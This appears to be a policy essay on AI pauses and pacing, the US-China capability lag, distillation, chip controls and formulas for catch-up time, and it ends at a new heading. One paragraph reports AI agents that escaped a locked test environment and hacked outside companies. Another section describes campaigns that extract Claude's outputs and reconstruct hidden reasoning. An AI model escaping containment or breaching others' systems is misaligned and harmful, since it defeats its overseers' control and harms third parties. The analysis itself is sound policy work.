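# Whether frontier AI pauses let trailing states catch up, and whether that helps

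## What a capability-threshold pause is and whom it binds

A capability-threshold pause is a halt on building artificial intelligence (AI) systems above a stated level of capability, while work below that level may continue. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023, about a week after the American company OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The institute, a non-profit founded to reduce large-scale risks from technology, called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. (Training is the costly computation that produces a model.) It wanted the halt to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time writing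 shared safety protocols. The institute said it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

The letter has drawn 31,810 signatures and much press coverage, but no laboratory announced a halt in response, and no government imposed the moratorium.

The call applied to every developer but constrained very few. A developer whose best system fell well short of GPT-4 gave up nothing by promising not to pass GPT-4 before the autumn, since it could not have done so by then anyway, and it could spend the six months improving. Future of Life Institute staff recognised this, writing in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), nine days after the letter, that the call addressed "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability". At the time that meant OpenAI and any rivals preparing a training run of similar size.

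The institute's staff also addressed the worry that other countries would catch up while the leading companies paused. They replied that nobody "wins" by developing systems that may prove uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for others to catch up. The second argument holds only for a short pause, but six months was the letter's minimum, and the staff conceded elsewhere in the same answers that the governance work they hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They thought a pause could build the political will for that work.

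A pause also needs a defined threshold. "More powerful than GPT-4" is not a quantity, and the institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy. A regulator can estimate computation before a run starts, but training methods improve, so the same computation yields a more capable system each year. A ceiling on computation therefore lets every developer, including the leader, gradually build more capable systems. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead proposes that developers pause when an evaluation reveals a dangerous capability. The moratorium calls of that year had no such trigger. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought that laboratories should pause on detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Such tests are a better guide to danger than the amount of computation, but they do not spread the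 burden more evenly, because the leading developer will normally reach the threshold first.

### Four arrangements that people call a pause

Proposals to pause or slow AI would have quite different effects on the gap between competitors. The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems at a given time. The *leader* is the state or company at the frontier, and a *follower* is one that is behind it but still advancing. The most important pair of states is the United States and China, because China is the only trailing state close to the frontier.

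If the leader scores 100 on some scale of capability and the follower scores 80, and each gains 20 points a year when nothing holds it back, then after a year with no agreement they will be at 120 and 100, with the follower still 20 points behind.

Now suppose that both agree to a ceiling of 100, the leader's current level. The leader has to stop at once, while the follower can continue for a year until it also reaches 100. The gap then stays at zero. The 2023 proposal would work this way if the pause lasted long enough. A somewhat higher ceiling, say 110, would only delay the result. The leader would advance for six months and stop, and the follower would catch up a year later.

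A mutual pause holds each party at its present level. If the leader is at 100 and the follower is at 80, neither may train anything better, and the 20-point gap lasts as long as the agreement does. The follower gives up more than it would under a ceiling, because it forgoes progress up to a level the leader has already reached.

In a unilateral pause only the leader stops, and the follower has promised nothing. For the first year the numbers are the same as under a ceiling, with the leader at 100 and the follower at 90 after six months and both at 100 after twelve. A ceiling would then require the follower to stop, but in a unilateral pause it can continue, and after two years it leads by 120 to 100. The objection that a pause would hand the lead to China must refer to this later stage. Its strength therefore depends on how much reason there is to doubt that the follower would stop at 100,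 or that the leader could tell if it didn't.

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Its effect on the gap depends on whose pace changes. Suppose the leader is at 100 points, the follower is at 80, and each gains 20 points a year. If only the leader halves its speed, the two are level at 120 after two years, but if both halve their speeds, the gap stays at 20 points.

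| Arrangement | Who may still advance | Leader / follower after 12 months | Leader / follower after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Both, at full speed | 120 / 100 | 140 / 120 |
| Ceiling at the leader's level | Follower, up to 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Mutual pause | Neither | 100 / 80 | 100 / 80 |
| Unilateral pause by the leader | Follower, without limit | 100 / 100 | 100 / 120 |
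| Pacing, leader only | Leader at half speed, follower at full speed | 110 / 100 | 120 / 120 |
| Pacing, both | Both, at half speed | 110 / 90 | 120 / 100 |

These figures are based on the assumption that the follower's speed is independent of the leader's, which may well be false. A follower can gain from the leader's work through published ideas, copied methods, theft, or *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Progress gained by any of these routes is called *diffusion*. If much of the follower's speed comes from diffusion, the follower will slow down some time after the leader stops, once it has absorbed what it can from the leader's work. The gap under a ceiling would then close later than the table shows, and perhaps not at all within a pause of realistic length.

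### Points and months

The *capability gap* is the distance between leader and follower on the scale, which is 20 points in the example. The *lag* is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The leader was at 80 a year ago, so the lag is twelve months. *Catch-up time* is the number of months the follower would need to reach a leader that has stopped. It is also twelve months if the follower gains 20 points a year, but twenty-four if it gains only 10, so the lag alone is not enough to calculate it.

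The lag depends on how fast the leader has recently been improving, so a gap that is large in points can be small in months. If the leader had been gaining 60 points a year, it would have been at 80 only four months ago, and the follower would be four months behind even though the gap in ability was unchanged. The lag can even shrink while the gap widens. For example, if the leader's pace rises from 20 to 60 points a year and the lag falls from twelve months to six, the gap grows from 20 points to 30.

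The lag is an even less reliable guide during a pause. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 100, the follower is at 90 six months into the pause. The leader reached that level six months before the pause began, so the lag is still twelve months even though the gap has halved. In a mutual pause, the gap stays at 20 points, but the lag grows by a month every month because the follower remains at 80 while more time passes since the leader reached that level. The capability gap and the catch-up time are therefore better measures for judging a pause, although the lag is usually easier to observe.

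Points are also an imperfect measure because capability has no natural unit. A gap of twenty points may separate two chatbots that differ slightly in polish, or a system that can break into a power grid from one that cannot.

### From pausing to pacing, 2026

For three years after the letter, a coordinated halt remained largely a proposal from outside the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, proposed a conditional version. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the company reasoned that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims. A worthwhile pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification. That is close to a mutual pause, and it would need both the United States and China.

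On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The next day, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it had 1,224 signatories and that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

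The signatories wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They wanted the ability to slow down if needed, and they left open whose speed would change and by how much. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called coordinated pacing probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe, and told the laboratories to start working on it together without delay.

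Later that month, Amodei (2026) turned the slogan into specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing, he meant that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He asked companies to give the evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and he wanted their governments to attempt coordination with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance. He wrote that the 2023 pause had made little sense because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. With current models, he thought an extra year or two of alignment work (making AI systems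 pursue what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. In the example, the leader would slow down by agreement, and restricting the follower's access to chips and models would be an attempt to slow it too, so that the gap does not shrink. The size of the lead would then limit how long the leader could go slowly, a point Amodei had already made in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk.

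Two months later, in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposed legislation with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that the point about authoritarian states appears to concern a pause that China does not join, and asked whether Amodei would want one that included all relevant parties. The question is reasonable, because fear of being overtaken is a strong objection to a unilateral pause, a weaker one to a ceiling at which the follower actually stops, and hardly an objection to a mutual pause that both sides keep. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build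 it safely, would apply to a pause of any design.

The American and Chinese governments have talked a good deal about AI but have not agreed on a limit. In September, China's commerce ministry announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The speech, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), also included a warning to "harbor no illusions" about the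 differences between the two countries.

Six days after that speech, Washington tightened its rules to keep Chinese companies from reaching advanced American chips through overseas data centres, as CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reported, and Beijing objected. Trump and Xi still met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, although he had long maintained that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two sides would negotiate them. At the same briefing he said he wanted China to get only older chips. Officials had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網.

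The two governments have not jointly announced a ceiling, a halt or a pace. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A report from the think tank IFP more modestly recommends that Washington use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Without some kind of verification, a ceiling is hard to distinguish from a unilateral pause because, as the example shows, the follower behaves the same way under both until it reaches the line.

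Anyone who recommends a capability-threshold pause as a way to level the field assumes both that the pause will close the gap and that closing it will help. The follower must reach the leader's level during the pause, even though the leader has stopped producing new work that the follower may have been drawing on. Near-equality must also be worth having, because it is fairer, because an agreement between equals is more stable, or because development under it is safer. Either assumption could hold without the other. A pause might close the gap but leave both sides readier to race when it ends, or it might fail to close a gap that would cause an agreement to collapse.

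## Measurements of how far trailing developers lag and what they borrow

Since 2023 the best Chinese models have mostly been four to ten months behind the best American ones. The longest consistent series comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score. For each day, Epoch measures how long ago the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model does that day, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

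A lag counted this way grows by a day every day, then drops suddenly when a new Chinese model appears. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that developers release models only every few weeks or months, so nobody observes the smooth curves on which such comparisons rest. Small differences in score can therefore change the lag a lot. In December 2025, when the data behind Epoch's average end, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, and the lag was about eight months. Alibaba's best model scored 1.5 points below o3, with a margin of error about 13 points wide. If it had scored half a point higher, Epoch would have counted it as level with o3, and the lag would have been at least two months shorter.

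The UK government's AI Security Institute compared China's leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed frontier models. Two of the Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported in 2026. For most of 2025 the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. Looking only at open-weight models may slightly overstate China's lag, since Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observes that some Chinese companies now seem to keep their best models to themselves.

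In October, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gave the researchers' estimate of the gap as three to six months. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It added that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricts access to its chips and American companies guard their models' outputs. The article does not name a source for the nine-month projection.

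| Source and period | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best American and Chinese models on the ECI | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute, most of 2025, in NDTV | Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 6 to 10 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026, in NDTV | The same | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
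| Hindustan Times, October 2026 | Researchers' estimates for Chinese AI | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch, autumn 2026, in Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Projection for Chinese models | Up to 9 |

The lag seems to have shortened in the first half of 2026 and may have lengthened since the autumn, but the evidence for either change is weak because the ranges overlap and the methods differ. In January, The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported that Justin Lin, who leads Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20 percent chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, and that Tang Jie of Zhipu thought the gap might be widening.

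### Why a percentage, a score and a lag seem to disagree

Some widely quoted figures that make the United States and China look almost level in AI mean little, because they are percentages of a rating whose zero point is arbitrary. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) reports that in Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, the top American model leads the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17 percent in 2023. Arena shows users two anonymous answers, asks which they prefer, and converts the votes into chess-style ratings. If the leader's rating is 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, and by the usual chess formula users would prefer its answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but reduce the gap to 1.6 percent.

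On tests with a fixed set of questions, percentage gaps shrink for a different reason. Once the best models of both countries answer nearly all the questions correctly, their scores must be close, however far apart the models are on harder work. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, summarising an earlier edition of the Stanford index, reported that the American lead on MMLU, a test of language understanding, fell from 17.5 percent at the end of 2023 to 0.3 percent in 2024. On MMMU, a test of more general reasoning, it fell only from 13.5 to 8.1 percent. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Fox Business that AI is very good at learning to do well on any given test, much like a student who crams for a college entrance examination. If trailing developers prepare their models for the tests more than leaders do, benchmarks make the gap look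 smaller than it is.

The company Artificial Analysis also combines many tests into an Intelligence Index, whose November scores showed a much wider gap between the countries. Tom's Hardware reports 65 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47, or 28 percent fewer, for the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and additions such as a measure of how often a model makes things up put the Chinese models slightly further behind. Harder tests help distinguish between strong models, but scores from before and after such a change are not comparable.

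The gap in ECI points and the lag in months do not move together either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, uses Epoch's data to estimate the point gap between American and Chinese models at six dates. The gap was 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 (after DeepSeek released R1), and 9 in November 2025. By then American scores were rising by about a point a month, so 9 points corresponded to a lag of seven or eight months. A later comparison in the report puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

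All of these series date a model by its public release, which may understate the American lead. ChinaTalk, in an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable models internally for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. Its author therefore adds two months to the American lead, a personal estimate. If American companies held models back longer for safety testing, this correction would need to grow. The lag measured by release dates would shrink even if nobody's capabilities had changed, and an observer could mistake the delay for Chinese catch-up.

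### How much of China's progress comes from the leader

China is six or seven months behind while American companies are advancing and Chinese ones can learn from them, but that lag doesn't show how far behind it would be without that help. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training material, espionage, and the use of American models in research. They argue that what matters to anyone considering a slowdown is the gap that would exist if American companies slowed.

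The Institute for Progress (IFP) has made the most cited estimate of how much trailing developers borrow. As ChinaTalk recounts it, IFP starts from the top American laboratories having about 16 times as much computing power (compute) as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of that lead, relying on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1. That leaves about 6.5 months, the same lag that 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports from dozens of tests.

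80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison makes sense if the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so that each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is 3.25, which gives

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute).

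With four times as many chips, China would face a ratio of 4 instead of 16, and the formula gives 6.5 months.

This formula's result depends only weakly on the compute ratio, which sources disagree about. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes a tenfold American advantage, which would amount to a lead of 11 months. The Chinese executives quoted by The Decoder described American infrastructure as ten to a hundred times larger, and a hundredfold advantage would amount to 22 months. The number of months per doubling matters more and is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten itself estimates that the tenfold advantage amounts to one to two years.

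*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the data. At that rate, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match a given model after eight to twelve months. This is a rough check on IFP's figure of 13 months, and it comes out a little lower. But trailing developers probably achieved some of the reduction in compute by distilling stronger models, so the lag without borrowing could be longer.

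IFP's estimate also assumes that American and Chinese laboratories use their compute about equally well. If Chinese researchers get more out of each chip, some of the 6.5 months comes from their own work. ChinaTalk thinks such an advantage is unlikely, following Epoch's Anson Ho, who argues that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and so should not find improvements more slowly. Chan, the Brookings scholar, put more emphasis on Chinese innovation when he testified to Congress. He said that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published genuine innovations which American researchers recognise. Both views can be right, because published Chinese ideas also help American companies.

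The evidence on distillation comes from easier cases than catching up with a rival. In one example described by Hindustan Times, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. DeepSeek had full access to the stronger model and was teaching a much weaker one a skill with checkable answers. A company trying to bring its own best model up to a rival's level has far less to gain from each example and sees only what the rival chooses to reveal.

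If the American lead is really two months longer than public releases suggest, China is about nine months behind. If compute alone would put it 13 months behind, borrowing of every kind saves only four months, less than the 6.5 attributed to distillation alone. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, makes the looser claim that the gap could almost double without distillation. A benefit of several months is credible on this evidence, but an estimate precise to half a month is not.

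Distillation is only one way to borrow from the leaders. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. American laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and for the simulated tasks on which they train models by trial and error. Suppliers often sell the same material for less some months later, so followers can save money by waiting. Followers also gain from theft and from talk among researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that researchers change employers and that laboratories reconstruct advances from public information. It cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Knowing that something is possible can be enough to make others try. Because of these other routes, ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit is somewhat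 larger than IFP's figure for distillation, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of this borrowing.

### Extraction campaigns and the defences against them

The largest numbers for distillation come from Anthropic, which sells the models in question and has campaigned for laws against copying them. In disclosures in February and June 2026, collected by SCSP, the company accused Chinese firms of using fraudulent accounts to query Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, 150,000 to DeepSeek and 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September it reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them, according to 80,000 Hours.

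SCSP cautions that no outsider has verified these counts, and some of the increase may reflect better detection. China has publicly rejected the accusations. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique. It is common, and American developers also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

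*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) finds Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe distilling leading models, including without permission. Hindustan Times notes that some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. The most revealing case may be ByteDance, the well-funded owner of TikTok. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would stop distilling other companies' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. According to a Chinese technology outlet's paraphrase, he reasoned that distillation lets a company keep closing the gap but makes it hard to overtake. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* mentions another reported motive, a wish to avoid trouble with the White House. Nobody has published how many months ByteDance lost by giving up distillation.

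Distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, as the White House conceded in an April 2026 memorandum denouncing "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Copying seems to help most with programming. MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software by itself. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of release, which suggests that each new American model was very valuable to it.

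American companies have made their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI hide the full reasoning their models produce before answering, and they use automated filters to detect extraction. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its models refuse. It says early evidence shows that distillers harvest 90 to 99 percent less data, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. According to OpenAI's account in ChinaTalk, hired attackers used to recover its models' hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 percent.

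Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Chinese intermediaries resell access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. A buyer of these logs never has to contact Anthropic. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. Programming is especially hard to protect because the customer's computer has to carry out many of the model's actions and can record them. A Chinese laboratory can also check copied code by running it. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation.

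If the new defences hold, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027, with the lag growing towards 13 months if IFP's estimate of the value of distillation is right. But Washington has been tightening access to chips at the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any increase is due to the defences.

### Chips and rented compute

The United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Its lead in chip production is larger. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Export controls prevent China from buying the fast memory that AI chips need and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which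 only the Dutch company ASML builds.

China therefore still relies on American chips. 80,000 Hours expects them to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026, although the Chinese government told its companies to hold off to protect domestic producers. Chinese firms bought more than a million gaming and design cards that fall just below the export limits, and smugglers have supplied other chips. The largest channel is renting chips in foreign data centres, which companies can use without importing them. In 2025 four engineers flew suitcases full of hard drives from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

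Enforcement can close some of these channels. After Malaysia began to require export permits under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. The tighter rules on renting servers, which Washington extended again in mid-November 2026, are too recent to measure this way. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Zhipu has delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. The two reports are consistent, but they cover only one company's schedule and a few months, and Zhipu may have had other reasons for the delay. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, so a rule on rented Nvidia servers will affect it less.

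Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in another article for ChinaTalk that China's other strengths do not make up for the shortage. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses most of it, and electricity cannot replace advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies also still buy specialised training data instead of producing enough of their own.

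During an American pause, the benefit of distillation would fade, but Chinese companies would keep whatever chips they owned or could rent. How long they would take to catch up depends partly on how fast they could advance with those chips alone.

### The states behind China

There is much less evidence about other countries. Anthropic, which wants the United States to stay ahead of China and has an interest in the comparison, calls China the only other country with well-resourced and highly talented laboratories pursuing the frontier. Model counts broadly support this. Fox Business reports that Stanford listed 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from all of Europe.

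The French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. It scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, about 12 points below OpenAI's o3 and 4.5 below the best Chinese model of the time. Anthropic had released a model at almost the same level six and a half months earlier. American scores rose by almost 13 points in that time, so despite the 12-point gap, France looked about as close to the frontier in months as China usually does. These figures are a year and a half old, and the margin of error on Mistral's score was more than 11 points wide.

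The United Arab Emirates has also built its own models. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B in 2023, with an ECI score 24 points below GPT-4's. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United Kingdom and the United States, but Google owns the company, so a halt on frontier work by the leading country would bind it too.

A pause with a ceiling at the American level would leave all these countries free to advance up to it, but in a pause of a year or two, only those with a capable developer and enough chips could do so. France has a capable developer and perhaps enough chips. The United Arab Emirates has shown that it can train a model, though not one near the frontier.

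Such states can still use much better models than they can build. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight Chinese model, and the best of those are only four to seven months behind the closed frontier, according to the UK institute's comparison. If China caught up during a pause and kept publishing its models, other countries could use near-frontier models without developing their own. They would depend on Chinese companies' willingness to publish, which Anthropic thinks is already declining.

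## Calculations of what a halt or slowdown does to the lead

China is six or seven months behind American companies. If those companies stopped, China would probably take longer than that to catch up, because it would gradually run out of new work to borrow. The economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how much longer it might take in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

Gan divides the follower's progress into two parts. Its own research carries it forward by a points of capability a month. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap G every month, because a follower far behind has a lot to copy and one close behind has little. Together they give

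follower's speed = a + δG.

Once the leader halts, only the follower moves, so the gap shrinks by a + δG a month. If the gap was G₀ at the halt, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

Here u is the ratio of the follower's gains from diffusion to its gains from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the follower was gaining four times as much from the leader's work as from its own.

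To compare T* with the lag, suppose that the follower was keeping pace before the halt, so that both were moving at a + δG₀. The lag is then G₀ / (a + δG₀), and dividing T* by it gives

T* / lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

Without diffusion, u is 0 and the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind catches up in six months. The ratio rises with u and has no upper limit, so a halted leader stays ahead longer if the follower has been borrowing more.

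Gan's main example has a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. The ratio is then 2, which requires u to be about 3.9, and diffusion supplies u / (1 + u), or about 80 percent, of the follower's progress at the halt. If the gap is 20 points, both sides had been gaining 3.3 points a month, and the follower's own research accounted for only 0.7 of them. After the halt, the formula gives these figures:

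| Months after the halt | Gap in points | Follower's speed in points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.7 |

The follower covers 14 of the 20 points in the first six months and needs another six months for the rest, because by then it has little left to copy.

### Where the twelve months come from

The lag and the catch-up time in this example are both judgments. Gan took them from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published on 5 August 2026 after about a week of brainstorming. The group put the raw American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan then worked backwards to find how much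 diffusion would make both figures true.

The 80 percent figure is derived from the estimates of the lag and the catch-up time, so citing it as evidence for the twelve-month catch-up time would be circular. It is also sensitive to the lag. If the catch-up time stays at twelve months, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58 percent. Anyone who could measure the share directly could use the formula to calculate the catch-up time instead. With a six-month lag, a share of 50 percent would give a catch-up time of 8.3 months, and a share of 90 percent would give 15.4 months.

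*America First*, a blog post from August 2026, suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American companies alone might slow Chinese companies too, with no treaty. The post describes this as speculation and proposes a new statistic, the proportion of each non-American release that derives from the public capabilities of American models. Nobody publishes such a figure, and the developers dispute what it would be. Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture and denied that the gains came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

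Gan's share is the fraction of China's current speed that comes from the leader. IFP's estimate that distillation recovers half of a 13-month lead cannot be used as a value for that share, because it measures how far behind China would be without distillation.

Besides the simple formula, Gan also has a fuller model in which progress accelerates. It covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it surpasses top human experts in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Median forecasts by members of the AI Futures Project put the start of this period between 2027 and 2030. In the model, compute doubles every six months on both sides. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so growth in compute alone doubles it every year. It rises further as better models help with the research. When Gan fits the model to a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up,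 diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

Such a follower is very weak on its own. At the same date and level of capability, its research runs at 13 percent of the leader's speed, which corresponds to 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. IFP puts Chinese laboratories' compute at a sixteenth of the American total, or about 6 percent, which would give them a quarter of the speed under Gan's square-root assumption. Gan also modeled a follower slightly stronger than that, with 27 percent of the leader's research speed and the same six-month lag. It gets 61 percent of its progress from diffusion and catches up in 9.1 months.

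Nine months is thus at least as plausible as twelve for the time a follower with China's compute would need to catch up with a halted leader, provided that Chinese companies devote a similar share of their compute to research and use it about as well. Nine months is still about 1.5 times the follower's lag. The finding that a halted leader stays ahead for longer than that lag is more reliable than any specific estimate in months.

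### Slowing down without stopping

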